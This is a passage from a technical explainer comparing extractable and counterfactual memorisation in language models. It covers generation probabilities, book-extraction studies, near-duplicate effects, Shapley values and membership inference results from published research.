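$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(s_t \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of the next correct token, given the prefix and all the correct tokens before it. A researcher can calculate the product without generating text, by feeding the whole passage through the model once and multiplying these probabilities.

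Suppose the model splits the reference number in the footbridge notice, 7719-KD-0482, into "77", "19", "KD", "04" and "82", with hyphens that are almost certain. If these five tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the whole number has a probability of about 0.01. Greedy decoding will never print it if another token is more likely than "77" at the start. Repeated sampling will produce it about once in every hundred attempts.

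The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n,$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that every attempt fails. With $p = 0.01$, 100 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) used this formula to define memorisation. They count a passage as memorised if $n$ attempts would produce it at least once with some chosen probability. To check the formula, they sampled 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched it. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy audits, includes the measure. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that don't write from left to right by multiplying the probabilities in whatever order the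 model fills in the tokens.

In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a greedy test missed a suffix that Pythia 12B had a 16.2% chance of producing in full under top-k sampling. The model ranked the correct token first at each of the suffix's first 36 positions, but second at the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore chose a wrong token there and never returned to the correct text.

Such cases are common. On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a large public set of corporate messages, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, and the rate rose to 9.04% with enough sampling. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted less at every number of attempts.

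A greedy test can also overstate how much memorized text an ordinary user would see, because it counts passages that sampling rarely produces. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, sampling needed more than 169 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate, if "extracted" means a 99.9% chance of at least one success.

The number of attempts to allow depends on the potential harm. One success in a thousand attempts may be enough for a thief who can test card numbers, but it matters less for a stock phrase. Hayes and colleagues therefore don't recommend a cut-off. Comparing scores also requires a fixed suffix length, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. If each token has a probability of 0.9, doubling the suffix from 50 to 100 tokens cuts the chance of extracting it from about one in 200 to about one in 38,000.

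### Whole books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models with public parameters. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that is known to be in the training data of Meta's Llama models and Pythia.

The method moves through a book ten characters at a time. At each position it takes a 100-token passage, uses the first half as the prefix, and calculates the probability that the model will continue with the second half, the suffix. A suffix counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token over the 50 tokens. The researchers checked this threshold against books the models had never seen. The method then calculates coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

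Coverage varied greatly, even at stricter thresholds. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
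| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most models had memorised little of most books, as with *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorised essentially all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49%, compared with 4% to 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Yet only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from the same Llama model. Such an average hides the differences between books, so it is nearly useless in a copyright case about a particular book.

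Coverage is a generous measure because the passages overlap heavily, which gives each character many chances to fall inside a successful suffix. High coverage also doesn't mean a user could obtain the book, because the test keeps supplying genuine text as prompts. The researchers therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* in one run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B part of the opening line and used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several promising continuations at each step instead of one. They inserted a chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter, but otherwise the model continued from its own output. This produced almost the entire book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

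### Counting near-copies

The book study still required exact suffixes. In March 2026, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, combined the probability scale with the similarity scale. They add up the probabilities of all continuations that are close enough to the original:

$$p_{\text{near}} = \sum_{v:\ \operatorname{dist}(v,s) \le \varepsilon} \Pr(v \mid c).$$

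Here $\operatorname{dist}(v,s)$ is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns $v$ into the true suffix $s$. The threshold $\varepsilon$ is the maximum number of these edits allowed, which was five in the main experiments.

Calculating the sum exactly is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two positions. Estimating a probability of 0.001 by random sampling would take about 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead use a form of beam search to collect up to 800 likely continuations, then add the probabilities of those within five edits of the suffix. The total can be too low, since the search can miss some near-copies, but it is never too high. The method takes about as much computation as 20 random samples.

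For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14% chance of producing the exact suffix and at least a 72% chance of producing a near-copy. Across the novel, 1,606 passages passed the 0.1% threshold in Llama 2 70B only when near-copies counted. In 1,289 of these, the exact suffix had a probability of zero, which can happen under top-k sampling because a single token outside the top k makes an exact copy impossible. The differences from the original text were often trivial, such as a space after a dash.

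The gain was also large on Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open research model. A greedy exact-match test extracted 0.61% of the passages, while the new method extracted 2.57%. An extraction rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it, since two tests can differ fourfold on the same model and passages.

### Why a failed extraction proves little

A model prompted with the opening of a passage may fail to produce the rest because it didn't memorise the passage or because the prompt was poor. The GPT-2 attack found 273 memorised samples by prompting with text from the web. Repeating the same prompts didn't reliably reproduce any of them, but nearly all came back when the prompt included everything that preceded the memorised part in the original sample. Similarly, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with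 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

Too few attempts can have the same effect. If a passage has a generation probability of 0.01, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. Three hundred straight failures are good evidence that the probability is below 0.01 for that prompt and decoding method, but they can't rule out a probability of 0.001, which would still pass the threshold in the book study.

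Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to converse rather than simply continue a text. When Nasr and colleagues ran their standard test on ChatGPT, only 0.02% of its output appeared to be copied from known web text. An auditor relying on this result would have concluded that the model was unusually safe, but the researchers later found a method that did extract memorized text from it.

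Repeated failure to extract a text is some evidence of weaker memorisation if it persists as the tests become more demanding. In the book study, coverage of several books levelled off as the prefixes approached 800 tokens, with large sections still not extracted. Those sections are probably less well memorised than the rest. But training can greatly increase a passage's probability and still leave it low. For example, if training raises the probability of each token in a 50-token passage from 0.3 to 0.7, the passage becomes more than $10^{18}$ times as probable, yet a user would still need about 56 million attempts, on average, to see it once.

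## In which cases must the two scores disagree?

Let $a$ be the average performance of the IN models on a text, and $b$ that of the OUT models. The counterfactual score is $a - b$. An extraction test uses only a model trained on the text, so its result depends on $a$ but not on $b$.

Suppose both scores use the same measure of performance, giving a model 1 if it reproduces a suffix exactly under greedy decoding and 0 otherwise. Then $a$ is the share of IN models that reproduce the suffix, and $b$ is the share of OUT models that do. The extraction rate is $a$ and the counterfactual score is $a - b$, so the gap between them is always $b$. If $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0$, both scores are 0.90. If $b$ is instead 0.85, the counterfactual score drops to 0.05 while the extraction rate stays at 0.90.

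In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) describe extractable memorization as an estimate of counterfactual memorization that assumes $b = 0$. They consider this assumption reasonable for long, complex strings, which a model has almost no chance of producing unless it trained on them. They warn that for short or simple strings, the estimate mixes up memorization with how easy the string is to predict.

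When both scores use exact reproduction, the counterfactual score can't exceed the extraction rate, because $b$ can't be negative. A text can still be easy to extract and have a low counterfactual score. A text that is hard to extract can have a high counterfactual score if that score uses a more lenient measure, such as per-token accuracy, which gives credit for partial success.

The two scores can also disagree by chance, because counterfactual memorization is an average over models while extractable memorization is measured on a single model. These disagreements have no consistent direction, unlike the ones below.

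### Text that a model can predict anyway

$b$ can be high because the text follows a pattern the model can learn from other text. The counting page, which scores only 0.01, is an extreme case.

The GPT-Neo experiments give a rough idea of how common this is. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which hadn't trained on the Pile. It completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. If GPT-2 is a fair substitute for an OUT model, then $a = 0.40$ and $b = 0.06$, and the average counterfactual score for exact reproduction is 0.34. GPT-2 is an imperfect substitute because it also trained on web text and may have seen some of the same phrases there. The sequences it completed were mostly runs of numbers, repeated tokens and common phrases.

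Shorter suffixes make $b$ larger. When Cooper and colleagues tested suffixes of only 10 tokens from Wikipedia passages, a model reproduced suffixes from passages it hadn't been trained on about 24% as often as suffixes from passages it had.

$b$ can be high even when no copy of the text remains. Ghosh and colleagues removed every copy of a string from a dataset in an artificial language. Of the three strings they tested, the most frequent was still the slowest to show a counterfactual effect. Frequent strings in that language share more grammar rules with other strings, so a model can learn to predict them from the rest of the data.

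### The effect of copies

The other reason for a high $b$ is that the same text appears in other documents. Suppose $k$ documents each contain a copy, each model's training subset includes each document independently with probability $r$, the inclusion rate, and one copy is enough to learn the text. A model trained on at least one copy then performs at level $a$, and a model trained on none performs at level $b$.

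Now score one of the copies. Every IN model has that copy, so the IN average is $a$. An OUT model lacks it but may have any of the other $k-1$. The probability that it has none of them is $(1-r)^{k-1}$, and in that case it performs at $b$. Otherwise it performs at $a$. The OUT average is therefore

$$a - (a-b)(1-r)^{k-1},$$

and subtracting this from $a$ gives

$$\text{score} = (a-b)(1-r)^{k-1}.$$

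Each additional copy multiplies the score by $1-r$. The table shows the resulting scores for $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.35$ at inclusion rates of 0.25 (used by Zhang and colleagues), 0.5, and 0.7 (used by Feldman and Zhang).

| Copies | $r = 0.25$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | Strict leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0 |
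| 10 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0 |

Strict leave-one-out removes only the scored document from the full dataset. If the dataset has two copies, a model trained without that document still sees the other copy and performs at $a$, so the score is $a - a = 0$. Leaving out large random subsets can give a score above zero, because some OUT models lack every copy. This happens more often when the inclusion rate is lower.

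Copies that each score zero can still have an effect together. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) points out that removing one of two duplicates leaves many kinds of model unchanged, but removing both changes them significantly. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the influence of a group of related examples is often greater than the sum of its members' separate influences. In the table's example, the leave-one-out scores of ten copies add up to zero, yet removing all ten lowers performance by 0.60.

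The Shapley value avoids this problem by dividing the credit among the copies. It credits each document with the average improvement it brings when the documents are added to the training set in random order. Only the first copy brings any improvement, and each copy is equally likely to come first, so each receives $(a-b)/k$. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, derive this result for groups of interchangeable training examples in which one representative is enough. They also show that leave-one-out gives zero to every member of a group of two or more.

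The Shapley value is also what you get by averaging the copy formula over all inclusion rates from 0 to 1:

$$\int_0^1 (a-b)(1-r)^{k-1}\,dr = \frac{a-b}{k}.$$

The Shapley value and the score at $r = 0.5$ are usually similar, but duplicates can make them differ. They agree for one or two copies, but for five copies the Shapley value is 0.12 and the score at $r = 0.5$ is about 0.04.

Extractability doesn't fall as the number of copies grows. A model trained on the whole dataset is trained on all $k$ copies, so extractability stays the same if one copy is enough and rises if more copies help the model learn the text. The proverb, which has thousands of copies, is therefore easy to extract but has a counterfactual score of practically zero.

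Removing all the copies together would restore the proverb's score to $a - b$, however many there were. It would not do the same for the counting page, whose $b$ is high because the page follows a general pattern.

The formula fits near-duplicates less well than exact copies, since a model may not learn everything in one version from another. With five versions of a text and $r = 0.5$, the formula predicts a score one-sixteenth as large as for a unique text. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* found a score about one-third as large in an experiment on answers that differed by a single token. That experiment measured performance by the model's loss, not its accuracy, but the much smaller drop suggests that near-duplicates only partly replace one another.

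### When one copy is not enough

Models rarely reproduce a string that appears only a few times in their training data, as Carlini and colleagues found, so the assumption that one copy is enough will often be wrong. Suppose a model needs at least $c$ copies to reach $a$, and stays at $b$ with fewer. The scored copy then makes a difference only when a model has exactly $c-1$ of the others. With fewer, the scored copy doesn't bring the total up to $c$, and with more, the model would have learned the text anyway. The score becomes

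$$(a-b)\binom{k-1}{c-1}r^{c-1}(1-r)^{k-c}.$$

The counterfactual score can rise and then fall as the number of copies increases. With $c = 3$, $r = 0.25$ and the same $a$ and $b$, the score is zero for one or two copies and 0.04 for three. It peaks at about 0.19 for eight or nine copies, then falls to 0.05 for twenty.

When a text appears exactly three times, a model trained on the full dataset sees just enough copies to learn it. Strict leave-one-out gives the full score of 0.60, since removing any copy leaves only two. Training on random quarters of the data gives only 0.04, because an IN model has just a one in sixteen chance of having both of the other copies. A text can therefore be extractable from the full model but score close to zero in a subset experiment, even though every copy was necessary.

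Real learning is probably more gradual than either version of the model allows. If $f(j)$ is a model's average performance after training on $j$ copies, the counterfactual score is the average of $f(j+1) - f(j)$ over the numbers of other copies in the subsets. Extraction from the full model depends on $f(k)$. The two scores must therefore disagree once the learning curve has flattened near the top, because the counterfactual score measures the curve's slope and extraction depends on its height.

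### Accuracy per token and exact reproduction

Greedy decoding reproduces a suffix exactly only if the model ranks the correct token first at every position. Until its first mistake, the model's output matches the true text, so it predicts each token from the same context as in a per-token accuracy test. An exact match is therefore equivalent to 100% per-token accuracy on the suffix, given the same prefix.

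An accuracy of 95% sounds close to that, but it usually isn't close enough. If errors are independent, the probability of getting 50 tokens in a row right is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 8%. At 99% accuracy the probability is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. An even chance of an exact match requires an accuracy of about 98.6%. A text with $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.35$ has a high counterfactual score of 0.60, yet an exact test on a 50-token suffix would miss it more than nine times out of ten.

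Errors in real text are not independent. A model that makes 20 errors on a 400-token page is 95% accurate wherever the errors fall. If they are spread evenly across the page's eight 50-token blocks, each block contains two or three errors and none matches exactly. If all 20 fall within one block, such as a table of figures, the other seven match. An extraction result therefore depends heavily on which part of the page the researcher tests.

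A text's counterfactual score can also be tiny even when training on the text determines whether it can be extracted, because a short secret has little effect on accuracy averaged over many tokens. Suppose OUT models correctly predict 49 of the 50 tokens in a suffix, and IN models predict all 50. The score based on per-token accuracy is only 0.02, but training on the text has turned a failed extraction into a successful one. If the researcher measured exact reproduction instead, the counterfactual score would be 1.

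The problem remains when performance is measured by log-probability. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that even if no token's log-probability exceeds the reference model's by more than $\varepsilon$, a span of $L$ tokens can be up to $e^{L\varepsilon}$ times as probable as under the reference model. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 50$, that limit is about 148 times.

If OUT models give each token of one suffix a probability of 0.9, an increase of that size raises the probability of generating the whole suffix from about 0.5% to about 76%. If they give each token of another suffix a probability of 0.3, the same increase raises the probability of generating it to only about one in $10^{24}$. The two suffixes have the same counterfactual score on the log scale, but only the first is extractable.

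### Ranking the same items both ways

The table scores the four invented training items with both methods, using illustrative numbers. It also includes two more invented items:

- The school song: the words of a village school's song, on a single page that the developer's training run repeats many times.
- The garbled scan: a page of badly scanned text that even the IN models fail to learn.

The counterfactual score measures how much removing one page from the training data changes the model's per-token accuracy on that page. The extraction score is the probability that a model trained on all the data generates the page's exact ending when prompted with the words before it. The endings differ in length, which a real study should avoid. The notice's ending is the reference number.

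| Item | IN accuracy | OUT accuracy | Counterfactual score | Generation probability | Counterfactual rank | Extraction rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School song | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| Footbridge notice | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 2 | 5 |
| Garbled scan | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | almost 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Counting sequence | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4 | 2 |
| Proverb | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.98 | joint 5 | 1 |
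| Fact about Canberra | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.50 | joint 5 | 4 |

Among the original four items, the notice moves from first place to last. The proverb does the opposite, going from joint last to first.

The school song scores high on both counterfactual and extractable memorization. The model can recite it because the training data repeats it, but all the repetitions are on one page, so a model trained without that page would not learn the song. Zhang and colleagues expect such cases, and suggest that a rare text may be easy to generate with the right prompt partly because it is rare.

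The garbled scan scores low on both measures, but it ranks above the proverb on counterfactual memorization. This is a good reason not to read much into the order of items with near-zero scores. An extraction test separates the scan from the proverb.

In the counting sequence, the model probably makes its few errors at the top of the page, before the pattern is clear, and can then count almost without mistakes. After that point, it is therefore much more likely to get 50 tokens in a row right than the 36% chance that an accuracy of 0.98 would give if errors were independent.

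Whether the scores disagree about the notice depends on the cut-off for extraction. A greedy test may well miss the reference number, but a generation probability of 1% passes the 0.1% threshold from the study of whole books, so with that threshold the notice would count as memorised under both definitions.

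## What happened when both scores were computed on the same training items?

A direct test would compute both scores for the same training texts, using the same models, and compare the rankings. The published experiments come close but don't do exactly this. Zhang and colleagues computed only the counterfactual score and compared it with the results of earlier extraction experiments on other models. Two studies from 2025 measured both effects on the same items, but they relied mainly on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset, and replaced exact extraction with a more lenient measurement.

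### Copies spread across documents

Zhang and colleagues searched RealNews for near-duplicates, which they defined as pairs of documents scoring above 0.7 on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1. About 38,000 of the 2.01 million documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual scores (the correlation was −0.39). Extraction experiments have shown the opposite trend. In the GPT-Neo tests, for example, the share of passages that a model could complete rose with the logarithm of the number of copies.

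A correlation of −0.39 is moderate, and a straight line through the data would account for only about 15% of the variation in scores. A straight line may fit poorly partly because the relationship is curved. Under the duplicate formula, most of the fall in scores comes with the first few copies. The correlation also leaves out the 98% of documents that have no near-duplicates, whose scores vary for other reasons.

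The bigger weakness is that the two opposite trends come from different models and different data. Zhang and colleagues ran no extraction test on their 400 RealNews models, so they can't identify any document that scored low on one measure and high on the other.

They also warn against treating the two kinds of memorization as opposites. A rare document that a model has learned well, like the school song, can score high on both measures.

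In the same study, the team also computed counterfactual scores for C4 and for a version of C4 from which Lee and colleagues had removed near-duplicates. The two distributions looked similar, and the highest scores hardly changed. One reason is that the filter was conservative and removed only about 3% of documents. It missed, for instance, placeholder pages that a school reunion website had generated for former pupils and that differed in little more than the name and school. Four of these pages scored between 0.02 and 0.04. Even a stricter filter would probably not change the top of the ranking, where documents score high because nothing else in the data resembles them.

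*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, by Meeus and colleagues, measured both effects on the same 1,500 records. The team took 1,000 unique question-and-answer records from Natural Questions, a public dataset, and left them unchanged. They made four extra versions of another 100 records, replacing one random token in the answer with another random token each time, to create 100 groups of five near-duplicates.

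They ran 1,000 separate fine-tunings of GPT-Neo 1.3B, each for three epochs on a random half of these records. They measured performance by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct token, so lower is better. The counterfactual score, which they call self-influence, is how much lower the loss on a record is when the training half included it. To measure reproduction, they prompted a fine-tuned model with the question alone and compared its greedy output with the true answer using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1.

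| Type of record | Self-influence | BLEU similarity to the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records and five times the similarity. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, training on a unique record made each correct token about four times as probable on average, while training on one version of a near-duplicated record made it only about 1.6 times as probable.

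Training on a unique record once per epoch greatly improved the model's predictions, but the model still could not reproduce the record, so BLEU scores for unique records were low. For example, a model that had trained on the answer was asked when the American footballer Brett Favre retired, and it wrote a fluent paragraph with the wrong date. That paragraph had a BLEU score of 0.086, compared with 0.062 for the model's answer to a question from outside the training data.

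The duplicated records weren't fully reproducible either. In one example, the model explained the origin of the name "Chilean sea bass" in two sentences that matched the source almost word for word, but it made up the name of the fish wholesaler who invented the term and gave the wrong decade. That answer scored 0.499 and would have failed an exact-match test. BLEU scores varied widely within the duplicated group, with a mean of 0.363 and a standard deviation of 0.313.

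### How much of the difference is exposure?

A model trained on all 1,500 records for three epochs sees each unique record three times and some version of each duplicated record 15 times. Any model should reproduce an answer better after five times as many exposures, so the higher BLEU score may have little to do with the copies being near-duplicates in separate records.

To check this, the study would have needed a third group of records, each appearing five times, with all five copies included or left out together. These records would have had the same exposure as the duplicated ones, and their BLEU scores would probably have been high too. But their self-influence would probably also have been high, because leaving out a record would have removed every copy.

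So the extra exposure probably explains most of the rise in BLEU, but self-influence falls because that exposure is spread over five records that go in and out of the training subsets separately. Meeus and colleagues found direct signs of this in a duplicated record that they examined closely, where the five training records with the most influence on the model's predictions were the record itself and its four near-duplicates. The researchers turn this pattern into a statistic, the influence margin, that could help an auditor spot groups of near-duplicates.

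The 1,000 models could also have been used to estimate how much all five versions of a record contributed as a group, with no further training. Each record was included half the time, so about one model in 32 should lack all five versions of a given record and about one in 32 should have all five, which makes roughly 31 models of each kind. Comparing the two kinds would have given an estimate for the whole group, though a less precise one than the published scores. The study doesn't report this comparison.

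The experiment shows that near-duplicates can lower a text's counterfactual score while the model gets better at reproducing it. It does not show that a low counterfactual score generally indicates extractability, because both numbers in the table are group averages and the study reports no correlation between the two measures within either group.

### Text that a model could have predicted

Ghosh and colleagues removed every copy of a string before measuring what a model could do without it, so copies can't explain their results. They used artificial languages, in which grammar rules generate strings of digits or letters. In the language for their main test, most rules have a preferred option that applies 95% of the time, so some strings come up far more often than others.

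The team chose three strings of high, medium and low frequency. For each, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B once on data that contained the string at its natural frequency, and once on the same data without it. They repeated each experiment three times. They then asked when memorization began, according to two measures:

- Recollection begins at the first epoch in which the loss on the string falls below a fixed threshold, here 0.2.
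- Counterfactual memorization begins at the first epoch in which the model trained with the string has a lower loss on it than the model trained without it.

By the first measure, the model memorised the most frequent string at epoch 6, the next most frequent at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. The second measure gave the reverse order, with the most frequent string last because it shares the most grammar rules with the other strings. The workshop version of the study, *Rethinking Memorization Measures in LLMs*, had reported in July 2025 that the measures disagree about the order.

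The reversal rests on only three strings, and it was less clear in a second language, where two of the three strings reached counterfactual memorization at the same epoch. When the team compared the most frequent 10% of strings with the least frequent 10%, recollection was clearly higher for the frequent strings, but counterfactual memorization was nearly equal in the two groups. It is safer to conclude that frequency strongly predicts recollection and has little consistent relationship with the counterfactual score. The order in which the model began to memorize the three strings also doesn't have to match their ranking by extent of memorization at the end of training.

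When the team increased the training set in steps from 16 to 1,024 strings, recollection rose because more strings were repeated and fell below the threshold. Counterfactual memorization decreased over the same range because a model that has seen more of a language predicts unseen strings better.

The measures also gave opposite results for two languages. In one, the grammar's options were equally likely, so strings were harder to predict. At the point where the model predicted new strings best, recollection with a threshold of 0.2 showed that it had memorised no strings in the less predictable language and nearly all in the other. By the counterfactual measure, it had memorised nearly all strings in the less predictable language and a smaller share in the other.

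Retraining without each string in turn would have taken too long for these larger comparisons, so Ghosh and colleagues estimated the baseline from unseen strings of similar frequency. They first checked on a sample that this came close to real retraining. Other researchers have proposed different shortcuts, such as the one in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026).

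A fixed loss threshold also only approximates a test of extraction. A loss of 0.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.82 per token. A string of 50 such tokens would usually pass a greedy test, but its generation probability is only about one in 22,000, well below the 0.1% threshold in the study of whole books. Like the greedy test and the probability test, the loss threshold applies the same cutoff to every text, however predictable the text is.

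### Checks on natural language

Ghosh and colleagues repeated the onset experiment on a collection of Shakespeare's writing and on web text in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali. The measures again gave different starting points for memorization. However, the team chose these strings by how well the model could predict them before fine-tuning, not by how often they occurred, so the experiments do not show whether frequency has the same effect in natural text as in the artificial languages.

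The team also examined 10,000 strings that a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduces from its training data. They gave the same prompts to OLMo-1B, a model of similar size trained on a different dataset. OLMo got at least 90% of the tokens right for 52.39% of the strings, and did at least as well as Pythia on 38.52%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a model could predict many of these strings from context, and that reproduction tests overstate how much a model has memorised.

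That conclusion is sound for some of the strings they list, such as runs of dates and numbered variables. It is doubtful for others, including verses from the Acts of the Apostles and the text of a software licence. OLMo probably saw those many times in its own training data. They can't be predicted from the rules of English, so both models probably memorised them. The comparison therefore shows that Pythia didn't need its particular copy, but not that it could have done without any copy. The team also reports no sensitive personal information among the strings, although one of their examples is a licence header with a programmer's name and email address.

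Code is a hard case for the same reason, because its strict syntax often leaves few sensible ways to continue. After an opening such as "range(10", almost any competent model will supply a closing bracket. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, therefore added a counterfactual comparison to their extraction test. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on Python programs and asked it to fill in a missing piece of each one. They counted a program as memorised only if the model's greedy output matched the missing piece to within an edit distance of about 10% and a control model's output did not. The control model was trained on other Python code but on none of these programs.

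By this test, the model memorised 17.6% of the programs when it trained on them directly. The rate was 0.9% when the model trained only on the prompts and a separate reward model, which scored its answers, trained on the missing pieces. Pappu and colleagues call comparison with a control critical for code. Their plots mark a region of possible false alarms, where the control also came close to the missing text, but they don't report how often a plain extraction test would have been wrong.

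The team also found that a model could pass an extraction test without memorisation or programming skill if the missing text appeared elsewhere in the prompt. One program made the same call to an encryption library twice, so the model could fill the gap by copying from the code after it. The researchers removed such programs before testing, along with any whose missing piece was shorter than 10 tokens.

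Their formal definition compares a model with one trained on everything except the program in question, but they used a single control that lacked all the programs. This saves a great deal of computation but changes what the test measures. The programs all came from one AI model working on similar cryptography tasks, so some may well resemble one another. Because the control lacks all of them, that resemblance can't lower a program's score the way near-duplicates lowered self-influence in the Natural Questions experiment.

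### When the baseline gets worse

The counterfactual score can also rise without the model getting better at the text. When a model trains on the same data for many epochs, its predictions on other text eventually get worse. The OUT models then do worse on the text, which widens the gap between them and the IN models even if the IN models have stopped improving.

To deal with this, Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter measure called contextual memorization. It compares the model's current loss on a string with the lowest loss that the model trained without the string reached at any epoch. They divide the difference by that lowest loss to get a score from 0 to 1. They scale their counterfactual score in the same way, but divide by the current loss of the model trained without the string. In this invented example, that model reaches its lowest loss on the string at epoch 10.

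| Epoch | Loss when trained with the string | Loss when trained without it | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

At epoch 5, the model trained with the string has a lower loss on it than the model trained without it, but not lower than the loss the second model reaches by epoch 10. The contextual score therefore stays at zero. By epoch 30, the second model's loss has risen, and the counterfactual score includes that rise as memorization of the string. The contextual score can never be higher than the counterfactual score, because it uses the second model's lowest loss over all epochs, which can't exceed its loss at the current epoch. For the same reason, contextual memorization never begins before counterfactual memorization.

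Zhang and colleagues trained their RealNews models for 60 epochs, and accuracy on new text had begun to fall by about the fifth. Part of each document's final score may therefore reflect the OUT models' falling accuracy. The problem is probably small in the Natural Questions experiment, where the loss on unseen records rose only slightly over three epochs.

Ghosh and colleagues don't claim that their contextual score is better for every purpose. The ordinary counterfactual score shows the earliest point at which someone could tell that a string was in the training data, which is what matters for privacy. The contextual score shows when the model has gone beyond what it could learn from the rest of the data. If anything, it moves counterfactual scoring further from extraction, because predictable strings have to meet a higher threshold. In the artificial languages, frequent strings had slightly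 lower contextual scores than rare ones.

### Detectable but not extractable

The unique Natural Questions records showed a large training effect with almost no reproduction. Research on membership inference has found the same combination in models trained from scratch. Hayes and colleagues used an attack that compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of IN and OUT models. They took the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to have been in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model, of which 713 had been. They then prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50.

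None of the 713 was extractable in practice. The easiest had a probability of about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. The attack's rating and the counterfactual score both depend on the gap between models trained with and without a text, but the rating concerns one particular model and accounts for how much the losses vary.

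Hayes and colleagues say their result shows no correlation between the two kinds of vulnerability, which may be too strong. The model was small and had seen about seven million texts once each, so hardly any of them would be extractable. When almost every text has an extraction score near zero, there is little variation for the other score to correlate with. The team also plotted only the texts that the attack ranked highest. The result does show that a text can have a negligible chance of being extracted even when there is strong evidence that it was in the training data.

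*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a similar gap in models trained on deduplicated web text. Membership inference scored higher than extraction in every comparison, sometimes reaching 0.97 while the extraction rate was zero. These results are weaker evidence about the counterfactual score of any single text, because they describe whole datasets and the method used only each model's loss, without retrained models for comparison.

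### How secure are the disagreements?

The best-supported disagreement between the two scores occurs when training on a text clearly affects the model but the text can't be extracted. This happens in both fine-tuning and training from scratch, even without specially constructed data. So far, the evidence comes only from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and larger models reproduce more of their training data.

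Only fine-tuning experiments on records that researchers altered by one token show directly that near-duplicates make the two scores diverge. The RealNews correlation makes the same effect likely for natural documents, but it involves only the counterfactual score. The scores also diverge for predictable text, most clearly in artificial languages, where experimenters could remove every copy of a string and know which rules remained. Checks on natural language and code point in the same direction but do not show how common such cases are.

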